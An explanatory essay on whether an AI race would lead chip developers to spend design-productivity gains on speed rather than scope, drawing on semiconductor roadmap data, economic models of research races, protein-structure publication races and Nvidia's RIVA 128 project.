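# Would an AI race turn gains in chip design productivity into speed?

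## Why might an AI race change how chips are designed?

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to be the first to build much more capable artificial intelligence, which runs on specialised computer chips. Over several decades, chip design firms have greatly raised their design productivity, the amount of finished chip design a team produces for a given amount of engineering work. They have mostly used these gains to build larger and better chips, while projects have taken about as long as before. An AI race could change that, because a developer who fears losing might prefer a good chip now to an excellent one some months later. Few authors have addressed this exact question, and most of the evidence comes from related ones, such as how the industry used its earlier tools and how AI might speed up its own development.

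Take a company whose ten engineers need a year to design a chip. It buys a software tool that makes each of them ten times as productive. If the work divided perfectly, the same ten people could finish the same chip in a little over five weeks, and the company would have it most of a year early. Or they could keep the old date and design a chip with ten times as much in it. The company could also keep both the chip and the date, and do without nine of the engineers. A rough identity ties these options together:

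design time = scope ÷ (productivity × team size)

Scope means the size, complexity and performance that a chip project aims for. Real work does not divide neatly into these terms, and engineers can spend any amount of time polishing a chip without making it larger. Still, a rise in productivity has to change at least one of the other terms, and the company decides which. Race pressure, the extra loss from being late when rivals may get there first, would push the company towards finishing earlier.

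### The stages of a chip project

A chip project begins with architecture. Engineers decide how many computing units the chip will have, how much memory will sit beside them, and what links it will have to other chips. They also set targets for power, performance and area (PPA), meaning how much electricity the circuit draws, how fast it runs and how much silicon it covers. Improving one of these often makes another worse.

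Engineers then describe the circuit in a specialised programming language, specifying how data should move through the chip at each tick of its clock. They call this level of detail the register-transfer level, or RTL. Software translates the description into a network of logic gates, small circuits of roughly four transistors each.

Verification means checking that the description does what the architects intended, mostly by simulating the chip before anyone makes it. A missed error can force another round of manufacturing, so teams put a great deal of effort into verification. Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification* reports a 2016 survey, commissioned by the design software company Mentor Graphics, in which custom chip projects spent on average 55% of their time on verification, up from 46% in 2007. Verification engineers spent more hours finding the causes of failures than on any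 other task.

In physical layout, engineers and their software place the gates on the silicon and route the wires between them. In Spencer and Seitz (1997), *Engines of Progress*, the chip designer Charles Seitz compared the result to a city seen from a skyscraper, with the metal wiring in coloured layers and the transistors hidden in the smallest features at the bottom. The finished layout is a data file of geometric shapes. Tape-out is when the team sends that file to be manufactured, and design time is the time from the start of the project to tape-out.

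After tape-out, a mask maker turns the design file into masks, the stencils through which a lithography machine projects light onto silicon. A factory (a "fab") then builds up the circuit layer by layer on wafers. Seitz likened this to photography, because a fab mostly doesn't need a new process for each new chip, just as a printer doesn't need different paper for a picture of your daughter and one of your boat. The comparison also suggests why better design tools do little to speed up fabrication, since lithography machines take about as long to print a pattern that engineers drew in a week as one that took them a year.

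Packaging is the step of mounting each finished chip on a base that connects it to power and other parts. Bring-up is the first work of getting a newly made chip to run correctly. Qualification is the set of reliability tests the chip must pass before volume production, and ramp-up is the increase in production from the first good chips to large numbers. If bring-up or qualification reveals a serious fault, engineers correct the design and the fab makes a revised version, called a stepping. The first version is usually called A0, and a major revision B0.

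Design work includes architecture, circuit description, verification and layout, as well as the part of bring-up in which engineers trace and repair faults. The tool in the example speeds up those stages. It barely affects masks, fabrication, packaging, qualification and most of ramp-up, which belong to post-tape-out time, the period from tape-out to chips working in quantity. A company in a race cares about design time plus post-tape-out time, or more exactly about time-to-capability, which runs from the decision to build hardware until that hardware does useful AI work in quantity.

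Design time differs from cadence, the interval between one product and the next. A firm whose chips each take three years to design can release one every year if it runs three teams with staggered starts. A firm that moves from releasing a chip every two years to releasing one every year may still spend as long on each design as before.

### What an intelligence explosion would add

Chip firms have long competed with each other. The case for expecting something different from an AI race rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and progress becomes very fast. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the feedback loops that could drive one. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and training methods that developers use to build the next AI systems. In the chip technology loop,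 AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA (AI chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (lithography machines). Better chips then allow more capable AI, which does better chip research. A third loop, in which AI and robots build more chip factories, falls outside chip design.

In the chip technology loop, a better chip adds more computing power to each turn, and a chip that arrives sooner lets the next turn begin sooner. Forethought argues that anyone trying to accelerate AI progress would start with software, which gives the quickest returns, and as those ran out would move on to chip design that doesn't require refitting factories. It is natural to infer that they would also choose a smaller or rougher chip to have it earlier, but this goes beyond the argument, which is about which kind of work to do first.

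The size of the potential productivity gain is uncertain. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* summarises one estimate by Anirudh Devgan, the head of the design software company Cadence. He credits transistor-level design, standard cells and the reuse of existing blocks with roughly a tenfold gain each, and AI-based tools with about a hundredfold. The figures are round, and Cadence sells such tools. But even a tenth of the gain he credits to AI would put every chip company in the position of the one in the example.

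### Where earlier gains went

The chip industry long worried that designers would be too slow to use what the factories could make. *VLSI Design Methodology*, a paper looking ahead to the microprocessors of 1982, assumed that a designer could lay out ten transistors a day and called that optimistic. At that rate, a complex processor would need over 60 person-years of layout, which the paper described as almost impossible to manage.

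The worry returned in the 1990s. In his half of Spencer and Seitz, William Spencer of SEMATECH, an American semiconductor research consortium, reported that chip complexity was growing by about 60% a year and design productivity by about 20%. Over ten years, those rates compound to a 110-fold rise in complexity and a sixfold rise in productivity. Spencer expected design costs, team sizes and the time that products took to become major barriers by the end of the century. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, gives a milder version of SEMATECH's warning, with manufacturing capability growing by 40% a year and design productivity by 20%. Those rates still produce a nearly fivefold gap after a decade, but Foster says the industry never felt the effects.

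One reason is that, by the industry's later estimates, productivity grew faster than SEMATECH's 20%. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), part of a planning document that chip firms drew up together, cites estimates by the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest that a designer produced about 4,000 logic gates a year in 1990 and 91,000 in 2001. By ITRS's *2009 Edition Design* (2009), the figure had reached 1.2 million, 300 times the 1990 level. That edition gives average growth of 39.6% a year, although growth between its own endpoints averages about 35%.

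Much of the increase came from copying circuitry. The largest step in the series, a gain of 340% in 1997, came when designers began to reuse small finished blocks. Reuse of very large blocks tripled productivity in 2007, and chips built from many identical cores doubled it in 2009. The rise in productivity is not in dispute, but the absolute numbers are uncertain. A Japanese working group put a designer's output of new logic in 1999 about six times higher than Gartner/Dataquest did.

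To see whether the gains shrank the projects, we can follow the same kind of product from ITRS's *2003 Edition Design* (2003) to 2009, because ITRS estimated the cost of designing a reference chip for a handheld consumer device in each edition. The fourth column below is the second divided by the third.

| Year | Logic gates in the reference chip | Gates per designer-year | Implied designer-years | Estimated hardware design cost |
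|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.0 million | 91,000 | 33 | $15.1 million |
| 2003 | 4.9 million | 125,000 | 39 | $20.1 million |
| 2009 | 31.6 million | 1,200,000 | 26 | $15.7 million |

Productivity rose thirteenfold in eight years, but the chip grew more than tenfold, so the work of designing its hardware hardly fell, and software took more effort. By 2009 ITRS put the software for the same chip at $29.6 million, nearly double the hardware cost. It also estimated that without the tool advances since 1993, the hardware design alone would have cost around $1.8 billion. Nobody would have paid that for a handheld device, so a firm with the old tools would have designed a much smaller chip. The 2001 edition ends with two similar alternatives to better tools, neither of which involves a later date. Either the cost of design becomes prohibitive or chips must have "less valuable content".

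The evidence on duration is thinner, and most of it consists of plans. In 2001 ITRS set out what the industry would need from a ten-person team over the next fifteen years. Output per designer was to rise from 1.2 million transistors a year to 117 million, while the time to design a new chip fell from 12 months to 9. By the identity above, the team would then design a chip 73 times as large in three quarters of the time. The 2003 edition repeated the schedule almost unchanged, with design time falling from 12 months to 9 by 2018. These figures are what planners thought necessary, and real projects may well have run differently. All three editions also describe design and verification as taking "months or years, with high uncertainty". That wording may have lasted through eight years of revisions only because nobody rewrote it, but nobody seems to have thought it had become wrong.

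Surveys of working engineers show the same pattern in scope and staffing. In Foster's 2016 results, about 31% of projects had designs of more than 80 million gates and almost 20% had more than 500 million, not counting memory. From 2007 to 2016, the average project's peak staffing rose from 7.8 to 10.5 design engineers and from 4.8 to 11.6 verification engineers. Growth then slowed. Siemens, which had taken over Mentor Graphics and its survey, reported that the two groups grew by 2.7% and 6.2% a year from 2007 to 2022. So firms were adding engineers while their tools improved, mainly to check designs that had become harder to check.

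Siemens measures the share of chip projects whose first manufactured version is good enough to go into production. Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, reports that this share fell from 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024, and that 75% of projects were behind schedule. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the share was 5%. The survey changed how it recruited respondents between 2022 and 2024, so the drop between those years may partly reflect who answered, but the drop from 14% to 5% came after that change. Foster, who leads the study, does not attribute the decline to a single cause and suggests that complexity has changed, with more processors, AI accelerators, embedded software and security requirements on one chip. Each failed first version sends the project back through the fab, so a more ambitious design can delay a chip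 both before and after tape-out.

### Why the gains went into scope, and whether the reasons would last

The most obvious explanation is that there was always more silicon to fill. Each manufacturing generation roughly doubled the number of transistors that fit on a chip, and factories were so expensive that their owners needed customers to use the new capacity. ITRS reports that "fill the fab" had been the rallying cry for design tools. A companion chapter, ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), calculates how much logic a team can fit on a one-square-centimetre chip with a fixed ten person-years of design effort. If productivity grows by 42% per generation, then by 2016 about 95% of the chip has to be memory, which takes almost no design effort. For designers to keep the freedom they had in 2001, productivity has to double with every generation.

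In a takeoff, the fast AI progress described above, the commercial half of this reason would probably fade, because fab owners would hardly need help finding customers if AI developers were queueing for wafers. But scarce wafers would give developers another motive to use the silicon well, since a wasteful design gets less computing power from each wafer. The old explanation also doesn't show that filling a chip must take long. Firms filled much of the new space with copies, and a chip made of many identical cores can grow a great deal with little extra design work.

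Another explanation is that customers paid for performance. ITRS offered a rule of thumb, which it called simplistic, that a designer could trade design time for clock speed at about 1% a week, because chips kept getting faster anyway. A team that takes an extra week therefore has to make its chip about 1% faster to keep up, which compounds to about 68% over a year. So being late always put a firm at a disadvantage, and many firms were in a hurry. In the market table of a later ITRS edition, portable consumer devices need twice the functions every two years and have a desired time-to-market of "ASAP", while medical devices are allowed more than twelve months.

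A race would make each week of delay matter more than the 1% rule implies, because that rule describes a market in which a late product sells somewhat worse, while in a race a rival who arrives first may keep the lead. Some chips in the ordinary market already faced something closer to a race. An executive of the design software firm Synopsys, quoted in Design & Reuse's *Design productivity can grow by 8X, says Synopsys VP*, said that for a small fraction of chips the market is so large that makers will get them out at all costs. For most chips, he said, productivity was a "crisis". It is reasonable to put AI accelerators in the first group. But performance would still matter in a takeoff, since computing power is an input to AI progress, so this explanation would probably still hold in part. How far it holds depends on whether finishing a month sooner is worth more than the performance a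 team could add in that month.

Launch dates also depend on manufacturing, because chip makers time new products to new manufacturing processes, which arrive in steps. A 2000 update to the roadmap defines each step, or node, as a shrink of the smallest features to about 0.7 times their previous size, and the table in Spencer's 1997 talk spaces the generations three years apart. A team that finishes its design before the process is ready has to wait, so it might as well keep improving the chip. Better design tools can arrive at any time, and ITRS points out that they are useful as soon as they exist, whereas a new process needs all its parts in place. A productivity gain that arrives halfway through a generation therefore tends to go into improving the chip that the team is already due to deliver.

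Some of those fixed dates would matter much less to a developer that builds chips for its own data centres, because it has no sales season to hit and no buyers' budgets to wait for. But faster design does not make a new manufacturing process available sooner, so a chip that depends on one still has to wait. A developer in enough of a hurry could use a process already in production and accept a chip that is slower or draws more power.

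None of these reasons comes from the tools themselves. ITRS lists turnaround time among the things designers trade against density, speed and power, and firms could have used their tools to shorten it. Mostly they did not, and given what customers paid and when factories were ready, they were probably right. But they made that choice under ordinary competition, where a firm did well by shipping a better chip on the usual date. They might choose differently if an adequate chip three months earlier were worth more to them than the best chip on time.

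## When does it pay to spend a design gain on speed?

Management researchers have studied the same choice for products in general. Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996), in *New Product Development*, model a firm that must decide when to launch the replacement for a product it already sells. In one of their examples, Apple's Lisa and Macintosh project of the early 1980s was so ambitious that it ran several quarters late, and Apple's shares lost more than half their value. In another, General Electric launched a refrigerator too early, with a compressor that failed in use, and had to recall and fix more than a million refrigerators.

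In the model, the market for the product closes on a fixed date, so each extra month of development is a month of lost sales. A team of fixed size improves the product at a steady rate through two stages. The first is design, and the second, called process, covers working out how to manufacture the product and testing prototypes. The total improvement is the sum of the gains from the two stages, and each stage may have a minimum length. The firm's product and a competitor's split the market in proportion to their performance, so a product three times as good as the competitor's takes three quarters of the market. The firm picks the launch date that maximizes total profit, without discounting later income.

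Cohen and colleagues prove that a faster rate of improvement always leads a firm to launch a better product, but not always to launch earlier. Within some range of speeds, a firm that gets faster should take longer to launch. That range starts near the slowest speed at which the project is profitable. At that speed, another month of work barely earns back its cost. A somewhat faster team improves the product more each month, so more months of work are worth their cost.

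Well above that range, speed does bring the launch forward. The paper gives a numerical example in which the market lasts ten periods and the best launch comes after 3.7. Putting a team ten times as fast into the same formula brings the launch forward to about 1.8 periods, with a product nearly five times as good. The firm takes part of its gain as time because a product that already has three quarters of the customers can't gain much more market share by getting better. So the result explains less than it seems to about why chip projects kept their length, and it depends on what an extra unit of performance is worth.

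### An illustration with one chip

A smaller model makes that dependence easier to see. It is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions, not measurements from chip projects. Suppose the quality of a chip, meaning its scope and PPA together, grows with the design work put into it:

quality = (p × D)^a

Here p is design productivity, D is design time, and a is a number that says how quickly returns diminish. If a is 0.5, four times the work gives twice the quality. Suppose also that a finished chip loses value at a steady percentage rate r for every month it is late, and that post-tape-out time is F months:

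value = (p × D)^a × e^(−r(D + F))

One more month of design raises quality by a/D in proportional terms, which is a large gain early in a project and a small one late. The same month destroys a proportion r of the value. The developer should therefore stop designing when the two are equal:

D = a/r

The best tape-out date doesn't depend on productivity or post-tape-out time. Ten times the productivity doesn't change it because the chip gets better by the same factor at every date. Likewise, a long wait at the factory lowers the value of every possible chip by the same factor.

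When a = 0.5, the best design time is 17.3 months if the value halves every two years and 4.3 months if it halves every six months. The table gives the results, with quality measured relative to the chip in the first row. The last two rows are for a developer who instead wants to match that chip's quality as soon as possible and gains nothing by exceeding it.

| Aim | Value halves every | Productivity | Design time | Quality |
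|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most valuable chip | 24 months | 1× | 17.3 months | 1.0 |
| Most valuable chip | 24 months | 10× | 17.3 months | 3.2 |
| Most valuable chip | 6 months | 1× | 4.3 months | 0.5 |
| Most valuable chip | 6 months | 10× | 4.3 months | 1.6 |
| Fixed quality, soonest | any | 1× | 17.3 months | 1.0 |
| Fixed quality, soonest | any | 10× | 1.7 months | 1.0 |

A developer with the open-ended aim uses the whole productivity gain to make a better chip, as firms mostly did in the decades of rising productivity, and shortens the project only if delay would hurt it more than before. A developer with the fixed target uses the whole gain to finish sooner, no matter how patient or hurried it is. People who expect AI to cut design times tenfold are assuming a fixed target, perhaps without noticing.

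Cohen and colleagues point out that the economic literature on research races usually assumes that firms race to a fixed level of performance and that the first to reach it takes everything. They think this is reasonable for a patentable breakthrough but less so for firms that compete by improving their products. A chip for training AI looks more like the second case, since a developer can almost always use more computing power.

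But a chip project also has something like a fixed target, a minimum quality. A developer that can buy good chips has no reason to make its own unless they are at least competitive, and a chip with too many errors is worthless however early it comes. Suppose the chip has to reach the quality in the first row to be worth making. When value starts to halve every six months, the developer would like to stop after 4.3 months, but at the old productivity the chip would then have only half the required quality, so the developer has to continue to 17.3 months or give up. With tenfold productivity, it reaches the required quality in 1.7 months and stops at 4.3 months with a chip 1.6 times as good as required. With this minimum, the project becomes four times shorter only when the developer has both the urgency and the better tools. This seems the most plausible account of how a productivity gain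 could turn into speed during a race, although no one has measured where the minimum lies for AI chips.

There is also little evidence on r. Cohen and colleagues cite a McKinsey study in which companies lost on average 33% of after-tax profit when they shipped six months late, but 3.5% when they overspent by half on development. If profit kept falling by 33% every six months, it would halve about every ten months, and the best design time in the illustration would be seven and a half months. Under the semiconductor roadmap's rule of 1% a week, value would halve in about 16 months, and the best design time would be nearly a year. Both figures come from ordinary markets, and neither was meant for this use.

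### A rival who may finish first

The illustration so far has delay costing something but no competitor. The simplest way to add one is a hazard rate, the chance that a rival finishes in the next month, given that none has finished yet. If this chance is constant at h, the probability that the developer is still first after D + F months is e^(−h(D + F)). When only the first to finish gets anything, the value of the chip has to be multiplied by that probability, and the best design time becomes

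D = a/(r + h)

Race pressure in this form has exactly the same effect as faster decay in the chip's value. For the patient developer whose chip loses half its value every two years, the best design time is 17.3 months. It falls to 4.5 months if a rival will finish in a year on average, and to 2.6 months if better tools let the rival finish in six months on average. So a developer's design time may depend heavily on its rival's productivity and not at all on its own.

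*Risky R & D with Rivalry* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1974) uses the same idea in a model of a firm planning its research budget. It represents the chance that a competitor gets there first as an "entry rate", which is added to the discount rate in the firm's best plan. The paper also shows that rivalry can deter a firm from starting a project it would have pursued alone, although it doesn't make a firm drop one it has already started. In the illustration, deterrence corresponds to a case in which r + h is so high that no chip, however hurried, covers its costs.

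The closest match to a chip designer's choice is a model of how long scientists develop an idea before publishing it. In *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017), each researcher has a breakthrough in private and must decide when to publish. Waiting makes the paper better but raises the risk that someone else publishes first. In a worked example from an earlier version (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013), a researcher with no competitors, who discounts the future at 10% a year and whose work gains value at 5% a year, waits 13.86 years. If there is one competitor, who has breakthroughs at an average rate of one a year, each waits 0.93 years. The same formula gives both results, with the competitor's rate added to the discount rate in the second case. Each further competitor's rate is also added, so three equal rivals add three times as much as one.

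Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when everyone gets better at discovering ideas, people spend less time developing an idea before publishing it, because a rival is more likely to publish first. When everyone gets better at developing ideas, so that each month of work adds a larger percentage to their value, people wait longer. AI design tools would probably have some of both effects. A tool that helps new teams start chip projects gives a developer more rivals and so a reason to release sooner, while one that finds large improvements late in a design gives it a reason to wait.

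In this model, when one researcher has breakthroughs more often than the other, the stronger one lets ideas mature longer because the weaker one is less of a threat. The weaker one hurries, and hurries more if the stronger one improves further. By analogy, an AI developer well ahead of its rivals might keep polishing its chips while those behind release rougher ones. The analogy is loose, because a researcher who publishes second in the model gets nothing, while an AI developer whose chip comes second still has the chip.

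#### What the runner-up keeps

That difference changes the numbers a lot. Suppose a chip that arrives after the rival's is still worth half as much as one that arrives first, and that post-tape-out time is six months. With the same rival, expected in a year, the best design time is about 11 months instead of 4.5. The rival has probably arrived by the time the developer's chip is ready, so saving a month of design only slightly improves the chance of being first. Under these conditions, a longer post-tape-out time does lengthen the best design time, because it reduces the gain from hurrying.

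Economists have reached similar conclusions about other kinds of races. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model scientists racing to publish. The value of a project has almost the same form as in the illustration, except that quality has a maximum. The second team to publish keeps part of the credit, and teams spend less time on a project when the gap between the first and second teams' rewards is larger. In *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982), firms do research faster the more an innovator earns, and slower the more an imitator earns. More rivals lead each firm to put in more effort if patent protection is perfect, but can lead it to put in less if imitation is profitable.

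Much of the disagreement about how a takeoff would affect chip design is therefore about how much a late chip is worth. If the first developer to reach some level of AI capability locks in its lead, a late chip is worth little, and the winner-takes-all formula is about right. If the second developer only gets a smaller share of a growing market, the pressure to cut design time is much weaker.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the pressure on labs to move fast in a takeoff. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster raises the risk of a catastrophe that destroys everyone's stake, but it improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A lab loses 0.25% of its payoff to discounting for each month of delay. Gan's parameters imply that it loses a further 2.5% a month from falling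 behind in the contest. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and this second loss would disappear.

Together the two losses come to 2.75% a month. In the illustration, that gives a design time of about 18 months, close to the patient case in the table. This is a surprisingly mild result for a takeoff, but there are two reasons not to rely on it. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at a speed assumed beforehand, so the 2.5% follows from that assumption and is not an estimate. Also, delaying a chip by a month delays AI progress by less than a month, since the labs have other chips.

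The larger problem is that Gan's whole takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, lasts 18 months. The figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A developer that started designing a chip at the beginning of the period and took 18 months would tape out as the period ended.

A fixed window like this brings back Cohen and colleagues' assumption that the market closes on a certain date. Suppose a chip's value is proportional to the time it has left to work before the window closes at month T. Then, with a at 0.5, the best design time is (T − F)/3, a third of the time left after subtracting the post-tape-out time F. For an 18-month window and six months after tape-out, that is four months. Productivity still has no effect on it. Even a developer without rivals would have reason to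 hurry if it expected progress to be that fast and cared mainly about what its chips did during the takeoff. A developer that expected to use its chips for years afterwards would have less reason to.

#### Rivals with a known position

With a constant hazard rate, the chance that someone wins next month is the same whatever anyone has done so far. Economists call this property memorylessness. Doraszelski (2003) explains that in such models, the knowledge a firm has built up from past research is irrelevant to how hard it works now. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that these contests are not really races, because no firm can ever pull ahead. Once firms can pull ahead, a follower that can't jump past the leader may drop out even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

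Chip projects are much closer to the second picture. A team that has finished its architecture is ahead of one that hasn't started, and firms announce products and manufacturing plans in advance, so a developer may know roughly when its rival's chip will arrive. The hazard is then near zero for a long time and very high around one date. The developer gains from finishing just before that date, but gains little more from finishing much sooner. If it can't finish by then, it might as well spend longer on a better chip, or stop.

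Cohen and colleagues get a related result from simulations in which a competitor's product appears partway through the market's life. The firm usually responds by launching later with a better product, and launches earlier only if the competitor arrives very late. They also find that the firm should improve performance most against a competitor of middling strength, and less against a very weak or very strong one. In their model customers keep buying both products, so a rival's arrival gives the firm a reason to improve its product as well as to launch it quickly. A race for AI capability could work somewhat like this if it depends on total computing power over several years rather than on the date of the first working chip.

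### Where the illustration breaks

The best design time multiplied by r equals the percentage gain in quality from 1% more design work. In the illustration, that percentage stays the same however much work has gone in, because the exponent a is constant, so productivity doesn't change the best design time. If the percentage falls as work accumulates, better tools shorten projects, and if it rises, they lengthen them.

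Higher productivity would shorten design time if there were a best possible chip. A given manufacturing process can fit only so many transistors on the largest chip a lithography machine can print, and beyond some point designers would have little left to improve. Suppose quality approaches a maximum, with the shortfall shrinking by a constant percentage for each unit of work, and choose the starting productivity so that the patient developer again designs for 17.3 months. Its chip then reaches 72% of the maximum. With tenfold productivity it stops after 4.5 months, at 96%, so most of the gain goes into speed even without a race. If value also halves every six months, it stops after 2.7 months, at 86%.

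Whether chips are near such a limit is an empirical question. For most of their history they don't seem to have been, because each new manufacturing process raised the limit before designers reached it. If AI tools improved much faster than manufacturing, designers might catch up with the limit, and it would start to matter.

The value of a is also a guess. The patient developer spends 8.7 months on design if a is 0.25 and 34.6 months if a is 1. A new tool could change a. If software quickly found the improvements that engineers now spend months on, and few remained, returns would diminish faster and projects would get shorter. If it kept finding large improvements, the developer would have a reason to keep running it.

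Some design work may also have a minimum length, because one step has to wait for another. If no team can design and check a chip in less than six months, the hurried developer in the table takes six months instead of 4.3, and more race pressure doesn't shorten that. Better tools that shortened the minimum would then let the developer finish sooner. Cohen and colleagues add that a firm should keep the less productive stage at its minimum and give all its spare time to the more productive one. This follows from their assumption that improvements from different stages add up. If chip quality instead depends on the stages multiplied together, each with its own exponent, each stage keeps the same length regardless of its productivity. Chips probably fall between these two cases, because good layout can only partly make up for a poor architecture.

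A developer can also use the gain to produce new chips more often, by overlapping its projects. With tenfold productivity, it could divide its engineers into ten teams, each able to do what the whole group did before, and start them 1.7 months apart. Each chip would take 17.3 months and be as good as the old ones, but a new one would tape out about every seven weeks. Overlapping also weakens the case for rushing any single project, since the previous chip is already in use. Cohen and colleagues similarly find that, for replacement products in general, the better the product a firm already sells, the longer it should take over the next one. The drawbacks are that each chip is built to specifications more than a year old, which matters more the faster AI is changing, and that each one needs its own masks and its own place in the factory's queue.

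## What did earlier races do to the designs they produced?

The best measurements of what a race does to quality come from biology. Hill and Stein tested their model of publication races, described above, on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures. The archive scores every structure by the same rules, regardless of who solved it or how important the protein is. Chip design has no public equivalent, so the evidence for chips comes from individual projects.

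### Racing to solve protein structures

To solve a structure, a team usually grows the protein into a crystal, sends X-rays through it and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. A better crystal or more time spent on the model improves the result. Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's scores into one index of quality: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model predicts data that the team had set aside, and how many of its bond angles are physically implausible. The archive calculates or checks all three, so researchers can't inflate their own scores. Hill and Stein measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out growing the crystal, often the slowest step.

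Hill and Stein counted a protein as contested if a second team had already deposited the same or nearly the same structure when the first team's became public. By this measure, about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were in a race. Because the measure misses every race in which one team gave up early, they also predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as which organism the protein comes from and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins with high predicted citations should attract more rivals, and those at the 90th percentile were in races nearly 10% of the time, compared with about 6% for those at the 10th percentile.

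The first two rows below compare these more and less important proteins. The third compares human proteins with those of other species. The time differences are based on fewer structures because some dates are missing.

| Comparison | Time saved | Quality lost (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| More against less important proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months (11%) | 0.7 |
| The same, minus the trend among less competitive groups | Over 4 months (20%) | 0.4 |
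| Human against other proteins | About 2 months | 0.2 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a loss of 0.7 standard deviations would move an average structure to about the bottom quarter. Important proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. But when Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the molecule, which is a good predictor of difficulty, the quality gap shrank by only a tenth. They also found that the same scientists did lower-quality work on their more important proteins. The time difference was smaller in that comparison and could have been due to chance.

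The second row compares other laboratories with publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose mission was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for the other laboratories, so they had less reason to fear a rival. Both produced work of about the same quality on unimportant proteins. On important ones, the genomics groups took slightly longer than usual, while the other laboratories hurried and their work was worse. Subtracting the genomics groups' trend from that of the other laboratories should remove the effect of anything that makes important proteins harder for everyone. The third row uses human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses but are, if anything, slightly simpler than other proteins.

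Hill and Stein conclude that competition itself causes the haste and the lower quality. The direction of these effects is hard to doubt, because comparisons with different weaknesses agree on it. Their sizes are less certain. The genomics groups, for example, rarely have a paper to write, which also affects how long they take.

A survey experiment showed a larger effect on time. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told a random half that a rival was almost certainly working on it and the other half that a rival was very unlikely. The 309 who answered said they would need an average of 11 months to finish with a rival and 17 without. Those told of a likely rival also planned slightly fewer checks, with a drop of 5 to 10% for substantial ones such as repeating the main experiment. Researchers in the other fields surveyed also said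 they would finish sooner with a rival. The projects were imaginary, and only about a tenth of the biologists contacted replied.

The penalty for losing these races is mild. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023) is an earlier study of the same archive, in which Hill and Stein found that teams who came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Winners got more attention, but not all of it. Researchers therefore spent noticeably less time on their work even though a runner-up kept much of the value, which suggests that an AI developer might hurry without believing that second place is worthless.

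Most of the structures were still useful despite their lower quality. Biologists can often work out what a protein does from a rough model, but designing a drug around it takes more precision. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures fall short of a proposed threshold for the detail needed in drug design, and about 45% fall short of one for accuracy of fit. A chip buyer's minimum standard would also depend on the job, so the same hurried chip could be acceptable for one use and not for another.

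Other teams later repaired much of the damage. When Hill and Stein replaced each structure with the best version anyone eventually deposited, about three quarters of the quality gap attributed to racing disappeared. The first improvement arrived after 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that re-solving structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. It is expensive because a better structure usually needs a new crystal and new data. In their example, a careful scientist reaches a given quality in a year. If a scientist instead rushes and publishes after six months, someone else still has to spend a full year to reach that quality. They contrast this with a survey of birds' egg proteins, where a rushed version covering half the species would save the next researcher half the work.

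A hurried chip probably falls between the two. Engineers can reuse its circuit description and verified blocks in the next version, but they have to pay for new masks and wait for the fab again.

None of this evidence shows what researchers do when their tools improve. Hill and Stein compare people with similar tools and different amounts of race pressure, but the case that matters for AI chips combines race pressure with improving tools.

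### Nvidia's RIVA 128

One chip project had both a pressing deadline and a better tool. By 1996 the graphics chip company Nvidia was close to bankruptcy. Its first chip, the NV1, was designed to handle 3D graphics, video, sound and game controllers. In *Nvidia*, a podcast episode by Sequoia Capital, an early investor in the company, chief executive Jensen Huang recalls that Nvidia sold 250,000 of the chips and got 249,000 back. The second chip, for the games company Sega, used a way of drawing images that the rest of the industry had abandoned. Huang asked Sega to cancel the contract but pay anyway, and Sega's roughly $5 million was all the money Nvidia had.

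Graphics companies then normally taped out a chip, wrote software for the first samples, found the faults, and taped out again. Huang says getting from the first tape-out to production often took a year to a year and a half. Nvidia had money for about six months. It bought an emulator, a refrigerator-sized machine that imitates a chip before it is manufactured, from a company that was closing down. Engineers plugged it into a PC and ran their software and all the games they had on the emulated chip. Huang guesses in Acquired's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2023), another podcast interview, that each image took about an hour to appear. Nvidia then taped out once and ordered production without waiting for a prototype. The work took six to eight months, and the chip worked the first time.

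Nvidia dates the launch of this chip, the RIVA 128, to April 1997. It sold a million units in its first four months.

The chip Nvidia built this quickly was neither small nor simple. Huang says it was the biggest chip anyone had imagined, with the fastest memory available, and that Nvidia priced it above what he thought any competitor would dare to charge. According to the IEEE Computer Society, it had 3.5 million transistors. Intel's main processors that year had about twice as many, so his claim about size can only apply to graphics chips. Still, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence*, Huang lists three inventions the design needed: a new circuit for preparing triangles, a small on-chip store for surface patterns, and an unusually wide connection to memory.

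The RIVA 128 supported eight of the 32 ways of blending colours defined in Microsoft's standard for PC graphics, so Nvidia had to persuade game developers to use only those eight. Huang says he learned of this too late and that they should have built all 32, so it was not a deliberate sacrifice. Testing with existing games would probably not have revealed the problem if those games did not use the missing modes. The chip's early drivers, the software that connects it to the PC, were also poor enough to limit its performance.

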